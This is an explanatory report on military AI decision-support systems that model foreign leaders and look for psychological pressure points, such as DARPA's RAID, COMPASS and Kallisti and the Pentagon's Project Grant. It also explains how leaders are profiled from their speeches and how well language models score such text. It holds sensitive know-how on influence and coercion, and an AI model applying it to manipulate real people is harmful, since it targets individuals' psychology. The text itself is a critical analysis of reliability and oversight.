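# Military AI that models adversary leaders and looks for psychological pressure points: reliability and oversight

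## What these systems are meant to do and what is publicly known about them

Governments have long employed people to work out what foreign presidents and generals believe and fear, and what they will probably do next. The United States is now paying for software to take over part of this work, and by some accounts so is China. The software is a type of decision-support system, which informs or recommends a human decision without carrying it out. The best-known military example of such a system is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for combining intelligence and directing forces. Maven has more than 50,000 users, according to *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the head of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence office. Commanders use it largely to find and strike physical targets, while software that models leaders has the harder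 task of predicting a person's next decision.

These systems are built around an adversary model, which represents what an opposing leader believes, wants and is likely to do. The model might be explicit, such as a written list of goals with a weight for each, or learned, such as a neural network trained on past crises. Analysts can use either kind to search for a pressure point, which is a belief, fear, goal or relationship of the leader that, if acted on, is predicted to change the leader's decision. For example, a ruler who stays in power through the loyalty of one general has a pressure point in that relationship, provided that the model describes it correctly.

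Governments look for pressure points to deter or compel adversaries. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, by threat or by reassurance. If an adversary is arming out of fear, a credible promise not to attack can deter it as well as a missile battery can. Compellence means pressing an adversary to do something or to stop something already under way, such as occupying a neighbour's land. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word in the 1960s, thought compellence was harder than deterrence, partly because a leader who gives in has to do so visibly.

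The process has six steps: data, profile, predicted choice, suggested pressure, human decision and adversary response. Suppose a government has massed troops on a neighbour's border. Analysts gather the leader's speeches, intercepted messages, troop movements and the record of earlier crises. From these, people or software build a profile, which might describe the leader as distrustful of foreign promises and afraid of looking weak in front of the generals. The adversary model combines the profile with the current situation to predict what the leader will do, for example by estimating a 30 per cent chance of invasion within a month. Analysts then run possible threats and offers through the model. A private warning might lower the estimate to 15 per cent and a public one might raise it to 40, so the suggested pressure would be the private warning. An official accepts, alters or rejects the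 suggestion, and the adversary responds.

Errors build up from the data to the profile, the prediction and the suggestion. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all four were sound would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and real errors are seldom independent, since a wrong profile distorts every later step. Officials also cannot see how the adversary would have responded to the options they did not choose, so a crisis that ends quietly is weak evidence that the advice was good.

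Governments keep most of this work secret. Outsiders rely on public sources and inference, and the strength of this evidence varies considerably. Official documents, such as contract notices, strategy memoranda and testimony, establish what an agency set out to do but rarely that anything works. Reporters add accounts from officials, who are often unnamed. Companies publish statements partly to sell a product.

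### Profiles before the software

Intelligence agencies profiled enemy leaders to predict and influence their behaviour before they used computers to do it. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer for a study of Adolf Hitler. Langer's team never met Hitler, so they read what they could find and interviewed people who had known him. They then listed the ways his career might end and rated suicide the most plausible. The psychologist Henry Murray wrote a separate analysis for the same agency that year, and its title lists both predictions of Hitler's behaviour and suggestions for dealing with him.

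Hitler did commit suicide, in April 1945, and the forecast has helped the reputation of psychological profiling ever since. But it is weak evidence that profiling works, because it was a single forecast about one man and gave no numerical probability. By 1945, military defeat had also left few other possible outcomes, for reasons that had little to do with Hitler's psychology.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later made the practice permanent. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post founded its Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior and led it for about two decades, until the mid-1980s. The staff drew on psychiatry, psychology, anthropology and political science. They used at-a-distance assessment, which means inferring a person's psychology from speeches, records and behaviour without examining the person.

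Their best-known work went to President Jimmy Carter in 1978, shortly before he hosted Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel for thirteen days of talks at Camp David, the presidential retreat. Post later recounted that the CIA prepared a profile of each man and a paper on what their differences meant for a mediator. The profilers described Sadat as impatient with detail and absorbed in securing a place in history, which the staff called a "Nobel Prize complex." They described Begin as focused on exact wording and more stubborn under pressure. These traits would now be called pressure points, because an appeal to legacy might move Sadat and patient drafting might move Begin. The first meetings between the two went badly, so Carter began carrying texts between their cabins, and they later reached an agreement.

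Nobody can say how much the profiles of Begin and Sadat contributed to the Camp David agreement. Carter also had advantages that a commander in a crisis will not have. Both leaders had come willingly, and he had thirteen days to observe them and correct the profiles.

The CIA recently built a chatbot that answers as a foreign leader might. Much of the earlier work on automatically predicting an enemy's moves came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research. That work began with problems very different from modeling heads of state.

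### RAID and COMPASS

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme aimed to build software that could estimate, during a battle in a city, what a group of irregular fighters would do over the next few minutes and show the estimate on the commander's map. Kott and Ownby (2005) explained in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations* that existing planning software produced good plans for friendly troops but did not account for the enemy's beliefs, emotions and biases, or for deception.

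RAID had two main components. The adversarial reasoning module took in terrain, weather, weapons, doctrine, culture and the psychological state of troops and commanders. In one approach the team explored, a cognitive model gave each simulated fighter beliefs, desires and intentions. The program then ran simulated copies of the fighter, called "ghosts", through many possible futures. The ghosts marked threats and opportunities, much as ants mark a trail, until their paths converged on a likely course of action. The deception reasoning module compared these predictions with the battle as it unfolded and flagged possible decoys, hidden units and feints. When several explanations were plausible, it gave each a likelihood, listed the assumptions behind it and linked it to the evidence.

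Kott and Ownby also describe how they would test all this, and DARPA has made public nothing as concrete about its current work. Five to seven experienced wargamers would play the enemy in an Army combat simulation. Another five to seven people would command the friendly side unaided in the benchmark games, while one or two people would command it with RAID's help in the test games. The researchers would then compare progress towards the objective, enemy casualties, friendly losses and harm to bystanders. They would also calculate the share of the software's predictions that were wrong and compare it with the human experts' share. Errors would include predicted enemy moves that never happened and actual moves that the software failed to predict.

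A test like that requires many repeated games and an answer that anyone can check, such as where an enemy squad stood ten minutes later. Even in such a game, the team put the number of possible courses of play in the first phase above 10^8,000. A head of state's decision about whether to go to war is a much vaguer problem, with hardly any repetitions.

In March 2018, DARPA presented COMPASS (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios) to industry as a tool for the "gray zone", the contest between states that stays short of open war. Roff (2018), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described its three parts. One piece of software would infer the goals and strategy of an opponent who might be hiding. Another would reconstruct the opponent's campaign, including who was involved, the timing and which moves depended on others. A common interface would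 join the two, follow the opponent's progress and go beyond prediction by recommending "probing actions", which are moves made at least partly to see what reaction they draw.

COMPASS took the opposite approach to psychology from RAID. Kott and Ownby had called it critical to consider emotional and cognitive factors. DARPA's specification for COMPASS assumed rational actors, who do whatever best serves their goals, and excluded theories about "human judgment, irrationality, biases, [and] cognitive limitations". Roff thought that this did not reflect the real world at all. Roff argued that what is rational to one person is irrational to another, and that software that assumes pure rationality may miss a strategy nobody has tried before.

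The exclusion has some merit, because a rational-actor model makes definite predictions that can be seen to fail, whereas a model with a free choice of biases can explain almost any behaviour after the event. But Roff's other objections do not depend on this one. The space of possible situations and actions is so large that either the computer cannot search it in useful time or the designers simplify it until the output gives little guidance. Language software trained on standard English copes poorly with social media, and worse with other languages whose context its builders have not studied. DARPA also expected human operators to "resolve ambiguity" in the output of machine learning whose workings they could not see. Roff was judging a design before anyone had built it, so these objections are reasons to doubt the system but do not show that it failed.

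### Kallisti

DARPA's next programme was originally called Theory of Mind, psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to other people. DARPA announced the upcoming programme in *Theory of Mind*, a special notice of 9 December 2024. The aim was to build an algorithmic theory of mind, a computer model that attributes beliefs, goals and strategies to another actor in order to predict its behaviour. The programme would help "national security decisionmakers" find the best strategies for "deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries", and would give them more options while preventing unwanted escalation.

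By late January the programme had become Kallisti, as The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025) reported. The word is Greek for "to the fairest", the inscription on the golden apple that in myth started the quarrel behind the Trojan War. The formal solicitation, DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025), followed on 6 February and named three things for bidders to model:

- what the adversary believes about the state of the environment, which may differ from the truth (a leader may take a naval exercise for the cover of an attack);
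- the adversary's risk and reward structures, meaning what the adversary stands to gain or lose and how much each outcome matters;
- the strategies by which the adversary tries to reach a desired end state.

These are close to the ingredients of textbook decision theory, but they are hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose a leader believes an invasion would succeed with probability *p*, values success at *G* and counts failure as a loss of *L*. A leader who weighs only these will invade if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Outsiders see only whether the leader invades. If the leader does not, he or she may have expected to lose (a low *p*), cared little about the prize (a low *G*) or dreaded failure (a high *L*). The right pressure depends on the reason, because a display of stronger defences is meant to lower *p* and a threat of punishment is meant to raise *L*. A model can therefore predict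 behaviour well and still recommend the wrong kind of pressure.

In the December notice, DARPA added the more technical aim of breaking an actor's strategy down into "relevant basis vectors" to "track strategy changes under non-stationary assumptions". Basis vectors are a fixed set of components that can be added in different amounts to make any item of a given kind, as a screen makes colours from red, green and blue. In a strategy, the components might be patterns such as military intimidation, economic pressure and negotiation, and the model would estimate how much of each the adversary is using at a given time. "Non-stationary" means that the mixture can change. This matters because a model fitted to a leader's past behaviour will keep predicting that behaviour after the leader changes course. Whether a few stable components can describe a government's strategy is an open research question,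 and DARPA presented it as one.

Kallisti runs for 30 months, which is short for such a problem. Its single phase is divided into sprints of 12, 6 and 12 months, and a team must meet the goals and metrics of each sprint before starting the next. DARPA put further information, probably including the metrics, in a non-public addendum that bidders had to request, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as success. According to *Wanted* (Keller, 2025), abstracts were due on 28 February 2025 and full proposals on 4 April, and DARPA expected to award several contracts.

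Little has become public since. The 26 February version of DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025) lacks the phrase "enabling deterrence and compellence", which ended the summary of the programme's aims in the 6 February version. DARPA gave no public reason for the change, but the December notice makes the purpose clear enough. A contracts website still listed no award in July 2025, and DARPA does not appear to have announced winners or published results after that. If work began in mid-2025, thirty months of work would finish around the end of 2027, so the lack of news does not necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

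Sweetspot, a contract-tracking company, described Kallisti as using simulated data to explore complex behaviour, "including irrationality and cultural factors". If that is accurate, DARPA has reversed the choice it made for COMPASS. But the wording is Sweetspot's, and DARPA's public synopsis contains nothing like it. Using simulated data would also create a problem, because a model trained on simulated adversaries learns whatever the simulation's designers believed about adversaries.

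The other source is a contractor, CoVar (2026), which announced in April a DARPA contract for Predictive Psychological Architectures for Decision-Making, research into how individual decision-makers' characteristics influence their behaviour. CoVar gave the goal as better human and algorithmic decision-making, delegation and trust, which sounds like research on a military's own personnel. The same science could be used to model a foreign leader, but CoVar does not say in its description that it will be.

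DARPA does not state in its public notices that Kallisti's "adversary" is a person. The word could mean a head of state, a general staff or a whole government, since modellers routinely assign beliefs, rewards and strategies to all three.

### Project Grant

The Pentagon has a second programme in this area, called Project Grant. It is part of a new artificial intelligence strategy that the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued on 9 January 2026. Defense One covered the strategy under the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The strategy sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", and Project Grant is one of two for intelligence. Its one-line official description gives its purpose as the "transformation of deterrence from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable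 results".

That line does not mention leaders, psychology or prediction, so it does not show whether Project Grant models individual leaders. "Static postures" presumably means forces stationed in fixed places, and "dynamic pressure" means activity that commanders adjust as the adversary reacts. "Interpretable results" could mean software whose reasoning a human can follow, or evidence that the pressure had an effect. Such evidence would address a known complaint. According to the Atlantic Council's *Information fires* (2026), American forces tend to record what they did but not whether it changed the adversary's behaviour, so the United States cannot measure whether its deterrence is effective.

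The most informative later disclosure came in May 2026 from Cameron Stanley, then head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the projects. Stanley told a House subcommittee that Project Grant and its sister project break down barriers between "Title 10 and Title 50 data". Title 10 of the United States Code governs the armed forces, and Title 50 covers much of the country's intelligence work. An analyst with both kinds of data could compare the movements of American ships with intercepted reactions to them. Predicting an adversary's response requires such data, whether the model represents one leader or a whole state. Stanley did not mention modelling leaders, and offered to brief members of Congress on the projects in greater detail.

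Stanley also named U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for deterring China, as a co-lead. In December 2021, Stone (2021) reported for Reuters in *U.S. builds new software tool to predict actions* that American commanders in the Pacific had built a similar tool to predict how the Chinese government would react to arms sales, military activity and visits by members of Congress to places such as Taiwan. The tool calculated "strategic friction", according to a defence official cited in VOA's version of the story. It used data since early 2020 on events that had affected relations between the two countries, and was meant to help the Pentagon judge whether an action would provoke an outsized reaction. Less than two years of events is a small sample for forecasting rare and severe responses. The tool also modelled a government, apparently without accounting for any leader's personality.

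The command now places more emphasis on how adversaries perceive its actions. In *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture*, a statement to the Senate, the admiral in charge, Paparo (2026), argued that every operation should connect physical activity to its informational effect, to "assure adversary cognition of U.S. capability and will". From this and Stanley's testimony, it is reasonable to infer that Project Grant measures how Beijing reacts to American moves and helps commanders adjust them. Whether the project includes a profile of Xi Jinping or anyone else remains a guess.

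Official information has since become scarcer. The January strategy called for a first demonstration of each project within six months, by early July 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any outcome for Project Grant. Andrew Mapes, Stanley's deputy, repeated the January wording in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), and in September the CDAO's website still carried only the same sentence about the project. That month an executive order required federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) found in November that the office had removed basic details of its priorities and organisation from its public site. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven.

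### Chinese work

There are no Chinese contract notices to read, so outsiders rely on military journals and leaks. *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (2023), by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveys the journals. Writers in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, discuss at length "cognitive domain operations", which aim to affect how an opponent thinks and decides. They are interested in using big data and language software to understand a target audience and tailor messages to it, and in more speculative ideas such as subliminal messaging. These writings show what officers and military researchers would like to have, but they are poor evidence of what China has fielded, just as a DARPA notice is poor evidence that Kallisti works.

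In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University had examined the documents. According to them, GoLaxy had gathered data on at least 117 members of the United States Congress and on more than 2,000 American political figures and other prominent people. The documents also described a system GoLaxy had developed to spread tailored propaganda through realistic fake accounts online. They pointed to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan but not in the United States. GoLaxy denied building psychological profiles or a network of fake accounts.

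If the documents are genuine, GoLaxy had files on named politicians, which no American official has acknowledged for Kallisti or Project Grant. But GoLaxy did less than those projects in forecasting. Collecting data on a legislator and sending persuasive messages covers the first steps of the chain and a form of pressure, but the reporting describes no forecast of what a national leader would decide in a crisis.

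The programmes differ most in whose behaviour they model, and the evidence on that point is uneven:

| Programme | Whose behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RAID | Irregular fighters and their commanders | Official research paper |
| COMPASS | Opponents in the gray zone | Official plans, as Roff described them |
| "Strategic friction" tool | The Chinese government | Press report citing a defence official |
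| Kallisti | "Adversaries", not further defined | Official notices; irrationality and culture appear only in a company's summary |
| Predictive Psychological Architectures | Individual decision-makers; use on foreign leaders would be inference | Vendor statement |
| Project Grant | Not stated; a focus on Beijing is inference | Official one-line description and testimony |
| GoLaxy | Named American politicians | Press report on leaked documents, which the company disputes |

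## Measuring a leader's psychology from words, voice and movement

A system that models an individual leader needs a profile of that leader, but adversary leaders won't take personality tests. Assessors therefore work at a distance, using leaders' public record, which is mostly what they say. The CIA's profilers of Sadat and Begin read such material and wrote narrative profiles. Political psychologists have since turned much of the work into counting, so that two people who apply the same rules to the same speeches should get the same scores.

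Analysts follow a similar routine whatever they want to measure. They collect the leader's speeches and interviews and separate spontaneous answers from scripted text, which somebody else may have written. They then code the words by fixed rules, compare the scores with those of other leaders, and repeat this as new material comes in. The comparison is necessary because a leader who uses a hostile verb in every fourth sentence about foreigners may be unusually aggressive or ordinary, depending on how other leaders talk.

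Dyson and Parent (2018), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, applied this routine to Vladimir Putin on a scale that few public studies match. They used software to code 1,057,709 words from his speeches and interviews on 13 foreign-policy topics, dating from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016. They compared him with eleven leaders of major powers, such as Angela Merkel and Barack Obama, and five leaders of what they called rogue states, such as Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il.

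### Operational code analysis

Dyson and Parent measured Putin's operational code, meaning a leader's beliefs about the nature of politics and the best way to act in it. Nathan Leites wrote the first studies of this kind after the Second World War, when the American government wanted help understanding how the Bolsheviks negotiated. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George reduced Leites's work to ten questions. Five are philosophical, such as whether political life is essentially harmony or conflict, and five are instrumental, such as how a leader should choose goals and handle risk.

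Early researchers answered George's questions by reading whatever they could find, so the answers depended a good deal on who was reading. Stephen Walker and colleagues replaced this with a counting method called the Verbs in Context System. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) applied it to the public speeches of George Bush and Bill Clinton.

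The system picks out each verb with which the speaker describes one actor doing something to another. The coder first notes whether the actor is "self", which covers both the leader and the leader's state, or "other". The verb then gets a value:

- +3 for a reward, +2 for a promise and +1 for an appeal or support;
- −1 for opposition, −2 for a threat and −3 for a punishment.

Dyson and Parent illustrate this with a remark Putin made about Chechnya in 2000: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The actor is self, the action is a punishment and the target is the bandits, so the coder records "self, −3, bandits" and moves on to the next verb.

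Two of the resulting "master beliefs" come from the same formula. P-1, the first philosophical belief, measures how friendly or hostile the leader thinks the political world is. I-1, the first instrumental belief, measures how cooperative the leader's own approach is.

P-1 = (positive verbs about others − negative verbs about others) ÷ all verbs about others

I-1 = (positive verbs about self − negative verbs about self) ÷ all verbs about self

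Both run from −1 (entirely hostile) to +1 (entirely friendly). They ignore intensity, so a bombing and a complaint each count as one negative verb. (The intensities go into two other indices.)

If a speech contains ten verbs about others, four positive and six negative, P-1 is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. If a translator softens two of the negatives into positives, for example by turning "warned" into "advised", six verbs are positive and four negative, and P-1 becomes +0.2. The leader's view of the world then appears mildly friendly instead of mildly hostile.

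Ten verbs is a small sample, but a longer text does not remove the problem if the softening is consistent. Every 1 per cent of verbs that moves from negative to positive raises P-1 by 0.02. In Dyson and Parent's data, the major-power leaders averaged 0.48 and the rogue leaders 0.15. A translator who softened about one verb in six from negative to positive would therefore raise the average rogue leader's score to the major-power average. Random mistakes instead pull every score towards zero. If the coder misreads a tenth of the positive verbs as negative and a tenth of the negative verbs as positive, a true 0.48 comes out as 0.38.

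Putin's P-1 was 0.48, identical to the major-power average, and his I-1 of 0.66 was slightly more cooperative than theirs. He stood out on the third master belief, P-4, which measures how much control over events a leader claims. It is the number of verbs about self divided by the total number about self and others. Putin scored 0.34, against 0.26 for the major-power leaders and 0.18 for the rogue leaders. Dyson and Parent read this as a preoccupation with control, which fits his biography. But the index only measures how often a speaker makes his own side the actor, so a president who likes to list his government's achievements will also score high.

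The averages also hid differences between topics and over time. Putin was exceptionally hostile on terrorism and Chechnya. On the United States, the European Union and NATO, his average P-1 fell from 0.54 in the period up to 2013 to 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, after Russia had intervened in Ukraine. Dyson and Parent compared the 21 months on either side of 28 February 2014 and found that his hostility rose only after the intervention. They concluded that Putin was an opportunist, because a strategist with a long-standing grievance against NATO would have sounded hostile earlier.

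Dyson and Parent's inference is reasonable, but the same data could also mean that the score followed the crisis, which would be worse for the method. Anyone who updated the profile in January 2014 would have seen little out of the ordinary. A leader who is planning a surprise has good reason to sound normal, though that is a problem of deception more than measurement. The analysts also could not have updated the profile quickly. They began with quarterly files but had to switch to yearly ones because, after they divided the speech by topic, three months held too few words to score.

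### Leadership trait analysis

Leadership trait analysis, which the American political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed, is a method that scores seven traits from a leader's choice of words. Hermann prefers interviews to speeches, since an unexpected question leaves the leader less help from staff. Her minimum for an adequate profile is 50 answers of at least 100 words each, so 5,000 words in all, spread over different years, audiences and subjects. The traits, with the kind of language that raises each score, are:

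- belief in one's ability to control events: verbs in which the leader or the leader's group plans or starts something;
- need for power: verbs of forceful action, of regulating others or of trying to impress them;
- conceptual complexity: words that allow for ambiguity and degree;
- self-confidence: "I", "me" and "my" where the speaker appears as the one who acts or has authority;
- task focus: words about getting things done, as against words about people's feelings and loyalty;
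- distrust of others: references to people outside the group that express doubt or suspicion;
- in-group bias, which some researchers call nationalism: favourable references to the speaker's own group, or to its need to defend itself.

To score conceptual complexity, for example, the coder counts words that suggest the speaker sees more than one possibility, such as "approximately", "possibility" and "trend", and words that suggest the speaker sees the matter as settled, such as "absolutely", "certainly" and "irreversible". The score is the first count divided by the sum of the two, so an answer with six words of the first kind and four of the second scores 0.6. The leader's score is the average over all the answers.

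In Hermann's account, leaders who score high on conceptual complexity look for more information and tolerate ambiguity, while low scorers quickly sort events into fixed categories. This would matter to anyone drafting a threat, because a low scorer might miss a carefully hedged signal. But the link between saying "certainly" and closed-minded thinking is statistical at best, and some people simply talk that way.

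The National Research Council's *U.S. Air Force Strategic Deterrence Analytic Capabilities* (2014), a study of tools for deterring particular adversaries, uses Saddam Hussein as its worked example. He differed from other leaders in Hermann's scores for nationalism, need for power, distrust and self-confidence, but scored much like them on complexity, belief in control and task focus.

The Council also reproduces an operational code for Saddam, which Walker and colleagues built from six speeches and compared with those of 20 other leaders. His P-1 was 1.47 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) below the average, and his I-1 was 1.24 below. Both figures are believable, but in the same table his belief in the usefulness of promises is 4.67 standard deviations below average. If leaders' scores followed a bell curve, fewer than two in a million would score that low. A more mundane explanation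 is that most leaders make promises at a similar, low rate and that these six speeches happened to contain hardly any. An analyst who saw only the words "extremely low" beside the score could easily take it for a striking fact about Saddam.

### From word lists to language models

Coders first did this work by hand and later used rule-based software such as Profiler Plus. Michael Young used the program to score Donald Trump's 2016 campaign speeches by both methods and compare the results with Trump's foreign policy in office. Unlike human coders, such software scores the same text the same way every time, but it can misinterpret what a sentence means. For example, it needs a special rule to avoid counting "We have never threatened our neighbours" as a threat because it contains the word "threatened".

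A language model can read the whole sentence, usually in the original language. The analyst gives it the coding manual, some passages that experts have already scored, and an instruction to explain its reasoning before giving a score. Researchers have mostly tested this approach on related tasks, not on the seven traits or the operational code.

In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues (2025) had ten models score leaders' speeches for populism, meaning talk that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. They counted a model with and without extended reasoning as two. The prompt followed the training course that human coders take, with the definition, a scale from 0 to 2, and ten speeches by politicians such as Tony Blair and Evo Morales, along with the experts' scores and reasons. The models then scored each of twelve new speeches from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro five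 times.

GPT-5's scores, with its reasoning set to high, correlated with the human average at 0.974 and reached 0.951 on a stricter measure that requires the same number and not just the same pattern. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model, reached only 0.608 and 0.482. Yet Scout's five runs agreed with one another fairly closely, so an agency that checked only whether the answers were stable would have missed how poorly they matched the human average. Most of the models also scored bland speeches too high and fiery ones too low. This is a problem for profiling because unusual leaders are the ones analysts most want to recognise.

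Twelve speeches is also a very small sample. Nearly all the British and Montenegrin speeches scored close to zero, so the high correlation depends heavily on the four from Turkey. A model that could only tell populist speeches from non-populist ones would do quite well on this set.

The evidence from party manifestos is broader. In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues asked models to summarise each manifesto's position on an issue and then place the party on a scale. Across six policy areas, the results typically correlated with expert surveys at between 0.87 and 0.92, about as closely as two expert surveys would agree with each other. A second run three months later correlated with the first above 0.95.

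Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) came closer to the profiler's task by measuring politicians' personality, which, unlike a party's policy, is not set out in a manifesto or any other document. They looked for two traits in German-speaking politicians' parliamentary speeches, social media posts and broadcast interviews: agency (roughly drive and assertiveness) and communion (roughly warmth and concern for others). They tested several kinds of algorithm against hand-coded sentences, then ran the one that scored best, the language model DeepSeek-V3, on 15,000 sentences. Politicians from left-leaning parties expressed more communion, but agency showed no clear pattern.

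Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, tested whether other analysts would have got the same result. They reanalysed the published data with 960 combinations of defensible choices, varying the algorithm, the prompt, the training examples, the sample of sentences and the final statistical test. The direction of the communion finding mostly held, but its size depended on which model did the coding. Gemma3 and LLaMA3 gave consistently lower estimates than the others. When the team drew 300 sentences from each party instead of sampling at random, most of the estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

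Some models failed outright. Teuken, for example, could not classify more than half of the texts in any set-up. Failures were more common for some parties than for others, so they could bias the comparison as well as weaken it. An older, much simpler algorithm that only learns which words go with which label did about as well as several of the neural networks. Linde and colleagues did not rerun DeepSeek-V3, because outsiders cannot reproduce the results of a model they reach only through a commercial service. Their analysis therefore does not show that Birkenmaier and Lechner's choice of model was wrong.

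A comparison of parties can tolerate a fair amount of such error because it averages over many politicians, but a profile of one president cannot. If the choice of model shifts the score, an agency would have to run several models and report the range. It would have to commit to this before seeing any scores, so that it couldn't pick the one it preferred.

Models have improved a lot since these tests, and today's best would presumably read a speech at least as well as GPT-5 did. Two doubts would remain even if they read perfectly. If a model recognises Putin's phrasing, its scores may reflect his reputation as well as his words, since it was also trained on thousands of articles about him. And agreement between a model and human coders shows only that they interpret the text the same way, because neither has examined the leader.

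### Speechwriters, strategy and translation

The oldest objection to all these methods is that leaders do not write their own speeches. Defenders answer that leaders choose their speechwriters and approve the text, and some think a prepared speech is the better guide because it gives the leader's considered view without being slanted by a question. Dyson and Parent tested the objection by scoring Putin's prepared and spontaneous remarks separately. The prepared remarks were marginally more cooperative, probably because they include so many speeches welcoming visiting heads of state. The difference was too small to change which group of leaders he resembled, so they combined the two sets. The psychologist David Winter found that Saddam's scores for three basic motives stayed fairly stable between more and less spontaneous interviews. This objection seems to be the most manageable one, because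 an analyst can check it for any leader who gives real interviews.

A harder problem is that leaders speak to achieve something. A president may threaten a neighbour to please voters or praise a rival he despises. Benoit and colleagues found a mild form of this problem on decentralisation, where the models' scores diverged from the experts'. Parties avoid putting unpopular positions into their manifestos, so the models, which had only the text, missed positions that the experts knew. Benoit and colleagues treat this as a finding about parties rather than a flaw in the method, which is reasonable for studying manifestos, but a profiler wants to know the positions that the party left out.

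Defenders reply that leaders' public and private beliefs are closer than a cynic would expect. Dyson and Parent cite research comparing the two, including a study of Saddam's public and private statements. They also quote Fiona Hill and Clifford Gaddy, who judged that Putin had stated his goals openly and directly. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Moscow whom they also cite, could not remember Putin raising NATO expansion in years of private meetings and calls with President Obama. Putin said little about it in public either, devoting 2.8 per cent of his foreign-policy speech to it.

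All of this is of some use for describing a leader's general outlook, but much less for identifying a particular plan, which is mostly what a commander in a crisis wants to know about. Dyson and Parent accept that they cannot assess Putin's beliefs about the "special operations" that he does not discuss in public, and that a body of private speech might force them to revise their results.

Translation gets less attention than it deserves. Dyson and Parent took Putin's words from the English version of the Kremlin's website, so the translators worked for Putin. Even an honest official translator may prefer the milder of two English verbs, and because of how P-1 is calculated, such choices add up quickly. The usual defence is that a constant slant cancels out when analysts compare like with like, and this holds for comparing Putin in 2015 with Putin in 2010 as long as the Kremlin's translation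 habits stayed the same. This is one reason to trust the shift after 2014 more than the absolute scores.

The slant from translation does not cancel out when Putin is compared with other leaders. Five of the eleven major-power leaders (Blair, Brown, Clinton, Bush and Obama) spoke English, so the software scored their original verbs but a translator's version of Putin's. Language models can avoid this by coding the Russian directly, but they may be more accurate in some languages than in others, which would create another slant. An analyst could check for this by having bilingual coders score the same speeches in both languages.

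### Passing states and lasting traits

Even an honest leader who writes every word and speaks English may be in an unusual frame of mind. Psychologists call such a temporary condition a state, as distinct from a lasting trait. Saddam's average complexity, for example, was ordinary for a leader, but Hermann's figures in the National Research Council's account show that it fell from 0.50 before the war with Iran and 0.55 during that war to 0.27 during the 1991 Gulf War. His distrust of others was 0.68 in the Gulf War and 0.39 when he talked about domestic politics.

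An adviser's recommendation would depend on whether Saddam's complexity score of 0.27 reflected a lasting trait or a temporary state. If it was a trait, he was a rigid man who needed a short, blunt message, and more pressure would do no harm. If it was a state, the stress of the crisis had probably narrowed his thinking, and more pressure might narrow it further and make him less able to see a way out. Peter Suedfeld, who used a related measure of complexity, took the second view. He found that Saddam's complexity dropped just before the decision to invade Kuwait and rose again once the invasion had succeeded.

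Defenders of at-a-distance methods can fairly say they know that scores vary with the situation, since they produced the figures. Hermann asks for material from many settings so that the average will reflect the trait, and she treats departures from the average as information about the situation. Suedfeld's result suggests that a sudden drop in complexity could serve as a warning. But scoring each situation separately means dividing the text again and again, and there is least text for the situation that matters most, a new kind of crisis.

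Another, more basic problem with the operational code is that the verbs it counts often describe what a state is actually doing. When Russian troops are fighting in Chechnya, any Russian president who talks about the war will use many negative verbs with "we" as the subject. This lowers his I-1 score whether or not his beliefs have changed.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the psychology in a text reflects the writer's temporary state and how much reflects stable traits. They studied 1,667 Reddit users, not leaders, and took three posts by each user from three different forums. GPT-4o filled in standard questionnaires as though it had written each post, which gave scores on 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk. Between 72 and 74 per cent of the variation in scores was between posts by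 the same person and only 26 to 28 per cent was between people, so the researchers concluded that "state beats trait".

That would be a serious problem for profiling if it held for presidents, but the figures are less reliable than they look. The 72 to 74 per cent includes measurement error as well as real changes of state. Harry and colleagues extracted the features of each post in two ways, once with word lists and once with a language model, and the two sets of scores hardly agreed trait by trait, with an average correlation of 0.06. They reply that whole profiles agreed much better, at 0.71. But that figure appears to use scores from before they put the questionnaires on a common scale, in which case two unrelated posts would also show some agreement.

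Having only three posts per person also inflates the between-person share of the variance. Even if every score were pure noise, the average of three scores would vary from one person to the next, with a third of the variance of a single score. Adding the full variance within each person to the denominator gives a between-person share of ⅓ ÷ (⅓ + 1), or 25 per cent. Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error inflates their between-person figure. Their estimates for single dimensions run from 25 to 31 per cent, barely above what an uncorrected calculation would produce from random numbers.

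Both methods detected some real signal, since they scored posts in a forum about suicide as more neurotic. Even so, the study is better evidence that software has trouble finding a stable personality in a few short posts than that people lack one. Hermann's minimum of 50 long answers therefore looks sensible.
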